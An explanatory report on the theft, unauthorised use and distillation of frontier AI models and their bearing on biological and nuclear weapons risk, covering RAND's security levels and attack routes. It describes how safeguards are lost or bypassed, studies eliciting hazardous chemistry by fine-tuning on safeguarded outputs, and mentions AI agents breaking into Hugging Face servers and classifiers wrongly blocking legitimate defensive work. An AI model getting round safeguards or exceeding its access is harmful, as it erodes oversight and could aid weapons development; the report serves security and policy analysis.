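# Stolen AI models and the spread of biological and nuclear weapons information

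## The concern and the terms needed to follow it

A handful of companies own the most capable AI models, run them on their own computers, and sell access over the internet. They train the models to refuse some requests, including those for help with biological or nuclear weapons, and watch for customers who try to get that help anyway. Since 2023, security researchers have warned that someone could bypass these safeguards by stealing the model itself. A terrorist group or a hostile state might then use a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) to learn dangerous biology or nuclear science, or to break into the government computers that hold such secrets.

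The argument for acting on this worry has four premises:

1. Someone can take a frontier model, or enough of what it produces, without the developer's permission.
2. The taker gains dangerous biological or nuclear information, either from the model directly or by using it to enter government systems.
3. The developer and the authorities find out too late to undo this.
4. Controls on access, set up beforehand, could prevent it.

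Premise 1 is false if developers can keep out everyone who tries to get a frontier model, including the intelligence services of large states. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the research by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. This is only limited reassurance, because a competent spy leaves no public record. The premise also covers more than theft of the model. An intruder might run it on the developer's own servers, or a customer might train a second model on its answers, so even perfect protection against theft would solve only part of the problem.

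Premise 2 requires the taker to gain something that textbooks, search engines and freely downloadable models would not have supplied. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. There may be no marginal risk if the model gets the dangerous details wrong or if everything it gets right is already public. There may also be none if the person was held back by a lack of laboratory skill or materials, not a lack of information. The route through government systems could fail if the important secrets are on networks with no connection to the internet. A sceptic has to show that both routes fail, since either one would be enough.

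Premise 3 combines two claims. The first is that nobody can undo the theft, which is almost certainly true once a copy exists in an unknown place. The second is that nobody can undo the harm, which does not follow from the first. Building a weapon takes people, materials and time, and a government that learned of a theft in the first week could still try to deny the builders all three. The premise therefore fails if the theft is discovered early enough to stop the weapon, even if it is too late to recover the model.

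Premise 4 fails if the controls are too weak to stop the people they are meant for. It also fails if the controls work but are pointless because a model of similar ability soon becomes free to download, and open-weight models have been catching up.

The probabilities of the steps also multiply. Someone who gave premises 1 to 3 a 70% chance each, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of the whole sequence at about 34%. Those numbers are only an illustration, and a much smaller chance might still justify expensive precautions when the possible harm is a pandemic or a nuclear weapon. But strong evidence for one step, such as evidence that developers' security is poor, does little to support the argument if another step is doubtful.

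### Weights, closed models and open-weight models

The most valuable part of a model to steal is its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts these numbers slightly to improve its predictions. When training ends, the numbers stop changing, and the finished model is in effect a very large file. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he spent almost half his time in 2023 thinking about how to protect that file, which was terabytes in size.

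Producing a file of weights costs far more than using it. RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At those prices, someone who already had the weights could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for what GPT-4 cost to train. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, and the computing power to run it. RAND judged the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. Computing power is more of an obstacle, at least for small groups, because a model measured in terabytes is too large for a laptop and the thief has to buy or rent specialised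 machines.

Companies have other secrets worth stealing, chiefly their methods for building better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that a brief chat can give some of it away. A state that wants to build its own frontier models may find the methods more valuable than the weights. The methods matter less here, because someone who wants answers about pathogens or reactors needs a finished model, which the weights provide.

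With a closed model, the weights stay with the developer. A customer's request travels to a data centre, where the model runs, and only the answer comes back. Customers who write software can send requests through a programming interface, and some developers let them adjust a model's behaviour, but they never receive the weights. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft.

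An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. He said some companies control every interaction a customer has with the helper, while others offer one that "you just get to take home". People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong because most developers withhold the training code and data.

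Publishing weights has benefits. Researchers can study the model, small organisations can adapt it to a neglected language, and a hospital can use it without sending patient records to another company. Cybersecurity defenders sometimes need open-weight models too. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models for its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. But nobody can recall weights once they are published. Platforms can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file still has it.

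Stealing a closed model gives the thief much the same access as if the developer had published it. Bengio and colleagues think theft could be worse than publication, because the stolen model might have none of the precautions that go with a deliberate release. These precautions include removing dangerous material from the training data and releasing the model to small groups first, and developers have less reason to take them if they plan to keep the weights private.

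### Which safeguards a thief would leave behind

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. A closed service uses several layers of them. A separate program called a classifier may read a request and block it before the model runs. If the request gets through, the model may refuse because of its training. Another classifier may check the answer before it reaches the user. The company also keeps records and looks for patterns across conversations, which can expose a customer who has split a dangerous question into several that seem harmless. It can then close the account or call the police.

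The trained refusals are the only safeguard in the weights, and whoever holds the weights can remove the refusals. The classifiers are separate programs on the developer's machines, and the records, account monitoring and bans all depend on requests arriving there. A thief who runs the model elsewhere sends no requests to the developer and has no account to ban.

Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards. Every part of that response relied on the model running on a system that Anthropic oversaw. If these people had used a stolen copy, Anthropic could not have read their conversations or cut off their access.

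It would be a mistake, though, to picture a closed service as sealed. Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still got past safeguards at a high rate, even as developers made models harder to trick. This cuts into the case for worrying about theft in particular: someone who can talk a closed model into helping has no need to steal it. What theft adds is privacy and persistence. On the developer's service each attempt leaves a record, and a trick that works today may stop working tomorrow, because the company can fix every customer's version at once. Nobody can push a fix to a stolen copy. (Nor will the thief get any improvements, so the copy falls behind newer models.)

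One other precaution, filtering dangerous material out of the training data, would remain in effect if the weights were stolen. A model trained this way may never have acquired the dangerous knowledge, and removing its refusals would not supply it. Filtering can also leave the model without some useful abilities.

### How the worry developed

RAND put the subject on the policy agenda with an interim report in autumn 2023. Its researchers identified about 40 ways to steal model weights, including through bribed or careless insiders and tampered supplies, and stressed that attackers already used such methods. They were not especially worried about the models of the day, but Sella Nevo, a co-author, told VentureBeat it was "eminently plausible" that models would matter to national security within two years, giving biological weapons as an example. A White House executive order that autumn required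 developers of the most powerful models to tell the government who held the weights and how they protected them.

Researchers at Stanford and Princeton, including Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, raised the main objection almost immediately. They argued in a policy brief that open models should be judged by how much risk they add beyond that of closed models or older technology, and that evidence of any added risk was still quite limited. They were writing about published weights, but the argument applies directly to stolen ones. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, thought it was already too late to worry about leaks, since people knew how to train models and plenty of weights were freely available.

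RAND published its final report in May 2024. It drew on interviews with 32 experts and defined five security levels. On the point the Stanford brief had raised, RAND wrote that how well to protect a model should depend partly on whether comparable capabilities were already available by other means. It also noted a lively debate about whether some models needed protection at all.

*Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, shows little of that caution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the series in June 2024. He described a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server" and argued that safety measures were worthless if a terrorist or rogue state could steal the file and ignore them. His main fear was that China would catch up in a race for superintelligence through theft, and weapons in the hands of smaller states were a secondary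 concern. But he thought that GPT-4's weights hardly mattered and that the danger lay with models a few years off.

So both RAND and Aschenbrenner were making forecasts, and Nevo's two years ended in late 2025. By then several companies had released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. That falls well short of showing that the models would help, but the question now concerned existing models rather than future ones. Theft also became a higher priority among security concerns. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what mattered most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights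 ranked eighth. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for a firm that sells security testing to AI companies, and people who work on AI security are likely to rate it as important. The ranking is evidence of what specialists worry about, but only indirect evidence of how large the danger is.

### The comparison with fissile material

Most of the comparisons in this debate come from nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner asked readers to imagine the Nazis having an exact copy of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. Policy writing more often makes the comparison to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would treat AI the way America treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Government agencies would define hazard levels, and each level would have its own required safeguards.

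The comparison has some merit. Fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to make, and enriching uranium takes an industrial effort that few states can manage. A thief who stole enough fissile material would skip that effort, much as someone who steals a model's weights skips the cost of training. In both cases, it makes sense to guard the part that is hard for others to produce.

The comparison between model weights and uranium fails because weights can be copied. If someone steals a kilogram of uranium, the owner has a kilogram less, and an inspector can discover the loss by weighing the stock. Police who seize the kilogram know that they have it all back. Someone who copies weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find, and recovering one copy does not show whether others exist. One stolen file could also supply any number of groups, whereas stolen uranium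 runs out. RAND expected that models running to terabytes would be easier to stop on the way out, but file size helps only while the copying is going on. The specialised chips that run AI models are much more like uranium in this respect, since they are physical objects that a government can count and track.

Other differences make weights look less alarming. Fissile material goes into the weapon itself, whereas weights provide information and advice, and their holder still has to find the materials and do the work. Aschenbrenner's comparison to duplicated bombs is right about copying but misses this difference, because a duplicate bomb is a finished weapon. Weights also lose their value quickly. Plutonium stolen today will be just as dangerous in fifty years, but a stolen model gives its holder an advantage only until an equally good one is free to download.

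## Three ways to take a model: stolen weights, unauthorised use and copied outputs

Someone can take a model by copying its weights, running it on the developer's servers without permission or training another model on its answers. News reports tend to call all three theft, but each gives the taker something different, and a control that stops one may do nothing to stop the others.

Weight theft means copying a developer's unpublished weights without permission. It is complete as soon as a usable copy is outside the developer's control, whether or not anyone runs it. Downloading an open-weight model is not weight theft, even if the user later breaks the licence.

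Unauthorised use means running a model on the developer's servers without permission and without obtaining the weights. This can be done with a stolen API key, a string of characters that identifies a paying customer. Anyone who has the key can send requests in that customer's name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on recent abuse of its Claude models, describes criminals with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters who stole such keys during break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

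Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely and legitimately distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but it is hard to say when distillation stops being legitimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a briefing from an industry body, treats distillation as authorised if a company distils its own model or if an open model's licence allows it. Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert campaigns on an industrial scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses a broader definition, which covers any systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs to improve another.

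A fourth, smaller case is the theft of stored text that a model has produced, such as conversation logs and unpublished research results.

| | Weight theft | Unauthorised use | Distillation | Theft of stored outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the taker ends up holding | A full copy of the model | Temporary access, and any answers received | A different model with some of the same abilities | Text, but no model |
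| Whether the developer can cut it off | No | Yes, once it notices | It can stop further collection, but cannot withdraw the new model | No |
| Which safeguards remain | Trained refusals, until the thief removes them, and any data filtering | Those that apply to the account | None reliably, though the new model's developer can add its own | None |
| How much capability is transferred | All of it, as of the day of the theft | All that the account can reach, while access lasts | Part of it, and the amount is hard to measure | Only what the text contains |
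| What trace it leaves | Perhaps a large outgoing transfer, then nothing | Records of logins, payments and requests | Records of many similar requests, unless the taker bought the answers elsewhere | Perhaps signs of a break-in wherever the text was |

Weight theft is probably the worst of the three for spreading dangerous knowledge, because the stolen copy includes any knowledge the model would have refused to share. No case of weight theft has been publicly confirmed, whereas developers have documented unauthorised use and distillation many times.

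### Stored conversations and research results

A thief who steals a log of a model's conversations cannot ask the model follow-up questions, but the log may contain answers that the model would have refused to give the thief. For example, if a developer lets vetted biologists use a version with fewer restrictions, the records of their conversations could include the material that the restrictions keep from everyone else.

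Users also reveal their own secrets in these conversations. Anthropic described a researcher who used Claude to redesign toxins for a state-supported programme and told the model to keep its descriptions of the proteins vague. Anthropic still learned enough to conclude that such researchers inadvertently disclose information useful for defence against biological threats. Someone who stole the records could also learn from them.

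Some companies resell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. They often keep records of the conversations too, without their customers' knowledge, and some sell them. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, used transcripts bought from outside vendors to train its models. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set up its own reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect the conversations. SenseTime and MiniMax wanted training data, not weapons information, but conversations like these could also be sold to buyers who want them for other purposes.

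### How distillation works

Distillation trains a "student" model to copy the abilities of a "teacher" model. The student is usually smaller or weaker. The distiller sends the teacher a large number of questions, discards the poor answers and trains the student on the remaining questions and answers until its own answers resemble the teacher's. This doesn't require the teacher's weights. If distillation works, the student also improves on questions outside the set, because it has learned ways of tackling a problem as well as particular answers.

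A model can be trained on quite a small set of another model's answers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 Chinese and English examples, and used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, how much the trained model gains depends partly on the number of answers and the computing power available for training.

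Many current models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. The reasoning is valuable to a distiller because it shows the student model how to reach the answer. Developers therefore hide or summarise it, and much of the effort in the 2026 campaigns went into recovering it.

Distillation does not replace pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, so the student model must already be fairly capable. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that blocking distillation would mainly affect post-training, the later stage that refines performance on particular tasks.

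### Why the safeguards may stay behind

The classifiers and account monitoring stay with the developer, as they do after weight theft. A student model could learn to refuse if its training data included enough of the teacher's refusals. But a distiller asks mostly about subjects like coding and mathematics, which the teacher seldom refuses to discuss, and has good reason to discard any refusals it gets. The student's training data therefore contains hardly any refusals.

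Experiments suggest that abilities and habits do not separate so cleanly. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tried to extract a model's abilities without its bad tendencies. They used an arbitrary preference for an animal as a stand-in for those tendencies. They kept the gains in ability and substantially reduced the transfer of the preference, but they needed special methods to do it. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) warns that weakened safety in a teacher model can pass to a student even through harmless-looking data, and that developers should be especially careful when the two share a base model. It is less clear whether a good habit of refusing would transfer as easily.

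The developer of a distilled model can train it to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that distilled models are unlikely to retain the original's protections, which is a reasonable claim about what gets copied. Whether the finished product has protections also depends on how much effort that developer puts into safety, which the original model's developer does not control.

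### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Anthropic published that warning on 23 February 2026, when it also accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

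Individual requests often looked harmless. Anthropic detected the campaigns because coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same request, all aimed at one narrow ability. It also matched account data to particular staff at Moonshot and DeepSeek. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

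Other American developers made similar complaints that month. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that Google documented attempts to extract abilities from its Gemini models.

Anthropic's September report covered seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them:

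| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
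| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

These figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February total. The periods differ, and Anthropic may have got better at detecting campaigns, so the real growth could be smaller. At its peak, Alibaba was sending nearly 3 million requests a day, an average of roughly one every hundred seconds from each account.

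The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much ability was copied. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic received requests this way from an IT operator working with data from a Russian defence agency, and those requests exposed live passwords for a government database.

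Two days before Anthropic's report came out, the US government made its own accusations in a joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They advised American developers to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share their findings with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

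According to the advisory, the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that this claim is hedged and concerns only awareness, not whether Beijing directed the campaigns. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the accusations as an attack on China's AI development.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. These errors don't undermine the general accusation, which agrees with what the developers reported, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on the list of models.

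Later in September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to recover its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, concentrated on two days in July, but does not say how many succeeded. This was attempted distillation rather than theft of stored outputs, because the operators had not broken into any database or reached users' stored conversations. OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence. Moonshot had already denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture.

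Anthropic published more than OpenAI did about how it identified those responsible. But it competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February disclosure to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Its claim that so many exchanges took place is easier to accept than its claim about how much they contributed to Chinese models.

Cutting off access, which a developer cannot do once its weights are stolen, seems to work to some extent against distillation. Lin reports that Zhipu's next model is behind schedule and that American efforts to disrupt distillation are putting pressure on Chinese developers in the near term. Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview models, which it does not offer to the general public. But resellers replace banned accounts within hours, and a ban does not remove the capabilities a student model has already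 gained from copied outputs.

### Hard cases

Paying for access under a false identity is unauthorised use, because the developer never agreed to serve the person who is actually using the model. Anthropic found an example in an account that someone had used to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, for a state-associated laboratory. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Claude helped with the application, and the classifiers did not block it, because the research had legitimate uses and its stated aim was to weaken the virus. The false identity defeated the safeguards that depend on knowing who the user is, though it left those on content in place.

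Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi, but some of them were running Claude on servers they had no permission to use. It makes more sense to call Moonshot the unauthorised user, since it knew where the requests were going.

A contractor has the developer's permission to run the model, but only for certain tasks. Running it for anything else is unauthorised use, although how clear this is depends on how clearly the developer wrote the rules. Copying the weights would be weight theft, and taking other users' logs would be theft of stored outputs. Contractors could be more dangerous than customers who use false names, because some may work with versions of a model that have fewer safeguards, and their logins attract little suspicion.

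A rival might also open a paid account in its own name and train a model on the answers. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar. The rival may therefore have broken a contract, even though it didn't hide its identity. By the reasoning applied to the contractor, its requests might also count as unauthorised use, because the permission excluded this purpose. Either way, training on the answers is distillation, and OpenAI's definition of adversarial distillation would cover it. Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation might not if the rival worked openly or on a small scale.

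Companies outside China also copy other models' outputs. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. A company that buys saved transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to the developer's terms.

### Whether distillation is theft

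The US and Chinese governments are closer on distillation than their public statements suggest. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July 2026 for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation does not. At a meeting that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to IP theft. They made no concrete commitments, and neither government has said exactly which distillation counts as theft.

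Just Security argues for punishing the Chinese companies because they used fraud to obtain abilities that cost American developers billions of dollars, and because the gains can flow to the Chinese military. It concedes that courts have not settled whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets, and says that a charge of unauthorised access to computers might fit better because the companies used false credentials. The legal case would then depend mainly on how the companies gained access. If they had obtained the same answers openly, the case for calling it theft would be much weaker, although the effect on the American developers would be the same.

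The Reuters review states that distillation is not illegal and is common outside China too. Critics also accuse the American developers of hypocrisy for calling it theft, since they trained their own models on text scraped from the internet, often without permission. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't affect whether a copied model is dangerous.

The legal argument reflects a disagreement about how much distillation achieves. An official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, data and model design. Just Security acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any particular campaign.

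So far the US government has accused more than it has punished. When it promised in the spring to fight distillation, Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese developers. CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the government had not responded to distillation by putting any of the companies on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. The Next Web observed that a developer who follows the advice to alter answers, but suspects the wrong customer, will give that customer worse answers without saying so.

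### How much dangerous knowledge distillation could carry

If the teacher model refuses every question about making a pathogen more dangerous, its answers will not contain the methods, and a student model trained on those answers cannot learn them from the teacher. A thief who has the teacher's weights is not limited to what its answers contain.

Copied outputs are still a concern when they contain little about weapons, because the student model may already have the facts. Its pretraining usually included a large amount of public scientific writing, and what it lacks may be the ability to connect the facts, notice an error or plan a long project. It can learn those abilities from answers about harmless subjects. Anthropic says its own research shows that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber operations even when the collected exchanges contain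 little about either. But it gave no figures, so an outsider cannot tell whether the improvement was large or barely detectable.

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's answers closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between it and an unrestricted frontier model. This is troubling because it means refusals do not fully contain what a model can do. However, the figure is based on written answers to eight tasks. Another AI model graded them, and in a separate check it caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. One wrong detail can ruin a chemical procedure, so closing 40% of the gap in scores does not mean closing 40% of the gap in the ability to make anything. The safeguarded model dated from 2024, and the figure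 could be quite different for current models.

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested only chemistry, so the 40% figure is weak evidence about biology and weaker evidence about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's statement mentions biology and cyber operations but not nuclear science. Distillation cannot pass on secret design information that was never in the teacher model's training data, but it could pass on better general reasoning in physics and engineering. The Frontier Model Forum says only that distilled scientific reasoning "may have an impact" on fields relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

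The companies in the 2026 campaigns mostly wanted coding, reasoning and the ability to carry out long tasks, but Zhipu went after cyber abilities. It began with Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and gave up when the safeguards interfered. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards weaker. Refusals can therefore help protect a model against distillation of a dangerous ability, but the distiller can switch to whichever comparable model has the weakest refusals.

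A terrorist group is unlikely to run thousands of fraudulent accounts and train a large model on the results, but it could download a student model that a company had trained this way and published. Several of the companies accused of distillation do publish their models' weights. The group could then remove whatever refusals the developer had added. To measure how much distillation adds to that danger, researchers would have to train two copies of the same student, one with the teacher's answers and one without, and compare how much each helps people with biological tasks. Anthropic may have done part of this in private. Until someone publishes such a comparison, estimates of how much biological knowledge distillation can transfer are largely guesswork, and there is even less evidence about nuclear knowledge.

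## How well developers protect their weights

A company can distil a model using only customer accounts, but stealing the weights requires getting into the systems of the developer or of another company that runs the model on the developer's behalf. The difficulty depends mostly on the attacker. Precautions that would defeat a hobbyist may not even delay an intelligence service, so RAND defined its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should withstand.

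### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these classes when they extended the framework to other secrets in 2026. The security levels (SLs) build on one another, so a developer at SL3 should also have every protection listed for SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Size of one operation | Typical measures added |
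|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with sensitive access | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme |
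| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state powers | Isolated storage, encryption while the model runs, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

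The SL3 row includes terrorist groups, crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. A developer that really had SL3 protection could probably keep out a terrorist group acting alone, but not the intelligence service of a large state. The groups most likely to need a stolen model's help with a weapon are therefore less able to steal one than large states are. A state that stole the weights might share them with a group it sponsors or lose them to another thief, but each of these routes requires a second event after the theft, so it is less likely than the theft alone.

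Reaching a security level also doesn't guarantee that a developer's weights are safe. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that can "likely thwart most" standard operations by leading state groups, and the top countries can carry out more than 100 such operations a year. If each attempt on a developer had a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

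The headcounts in the table date from 2024, and AI has made them less reliable. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the hacking skills of AI models had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. It based this on cases involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its most capable ones. If Anthropic is right, a small criminal group may now manage some of what used to take a hundred specialists, and SL3 protection would stop fewer attackers than RAND expected. But states still have advantages that a model cannot give criminals, such as legal cover and the power to tap a country's communications.

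### Thirty-eight routes in nine categories

RAND listed 38 routes that an attacker could take towards a model's weights and grouped them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI systems
- gaining access to data or networks that are hard to reach
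- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted employees.

RAND counts distillation as an attack specific to AI systems. RAND's researchers included an attack route if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts said that secret cases existed. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the routes. Most of the evidence comes from attacks on other targets, such as intelligence agencies, nuclear facilities, Google and Microsoft. It shows that the methods work, but not how often anyone has tried them on an AI company.

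Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A developer with excellent software security could still lose its weights if a technician took a bribe or someone left a spare copy on a poorly guarded server. RAND also identified eight attack routes that are probably feasible for states but not for criminals or terrorists. A company that has planned only for criminals may never have considered them.

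The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about states and espionage through people, buildings and suppliers. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could ever significantly hinder the most capable states. If either group is right, SL4 and SL5 are a poor use of money. They are worth the money only if the extra protection makes theft slow and expensive enough that states succeed less often.

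### From good practice to SL3

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of security measures that any competent technology company should take anyway. They don't deal with insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2.

At SL3, the developer reduces the number of people who can access the weights. Everyone else who needs the model uses software that can run it but makes the weights hard to copy. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, and decoys help expose anyone looking for secrets. The security team assumes that an attacker already has undetected access, so it sets up two independent layers of defence.

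Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with access to the weights had to come down to the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better software for working with the model would ease the conflict, because researchers who can run experiments through a restricted interface seldom need the weights themselves.

### What SL4 and SL5 would demand

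At SL4, a developer has hardware, not just software, enforce the rules at critical points. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit but not in use. A chip has to decrypt the weights to run a model, and an intruder who controls the machine at that moment could copy them. Confidential computing, one of the SL4 measures, decrypts the weights inside a sealed part of the chip that even the machine's administrators cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although the technology was not yet ready for production use in mid-2024.

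Another measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. It relies on the difference in size between an answer, which may be a few kilobytes, and the weights, which are terabytes. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to leave, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit is less useful for a busy public service. A trillion tokens of answers is roughly four terabytes, so a service that produced that many in a day would send out as much data in normal traffic as a large model's weights contain. This may be partly why the experts argued so heatedly about these limits. Some called them incredibly useful, with little burden on legitimate users, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm those users.

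At SL4, the company also tests employees' integrity from time to time. It vets investors too, because an investor could push it into a partnership that gives an outsider access. At SL5, a supervisor accompanies everyone who enters the secure area, and the company protects its executives and those who handle sensitive material. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

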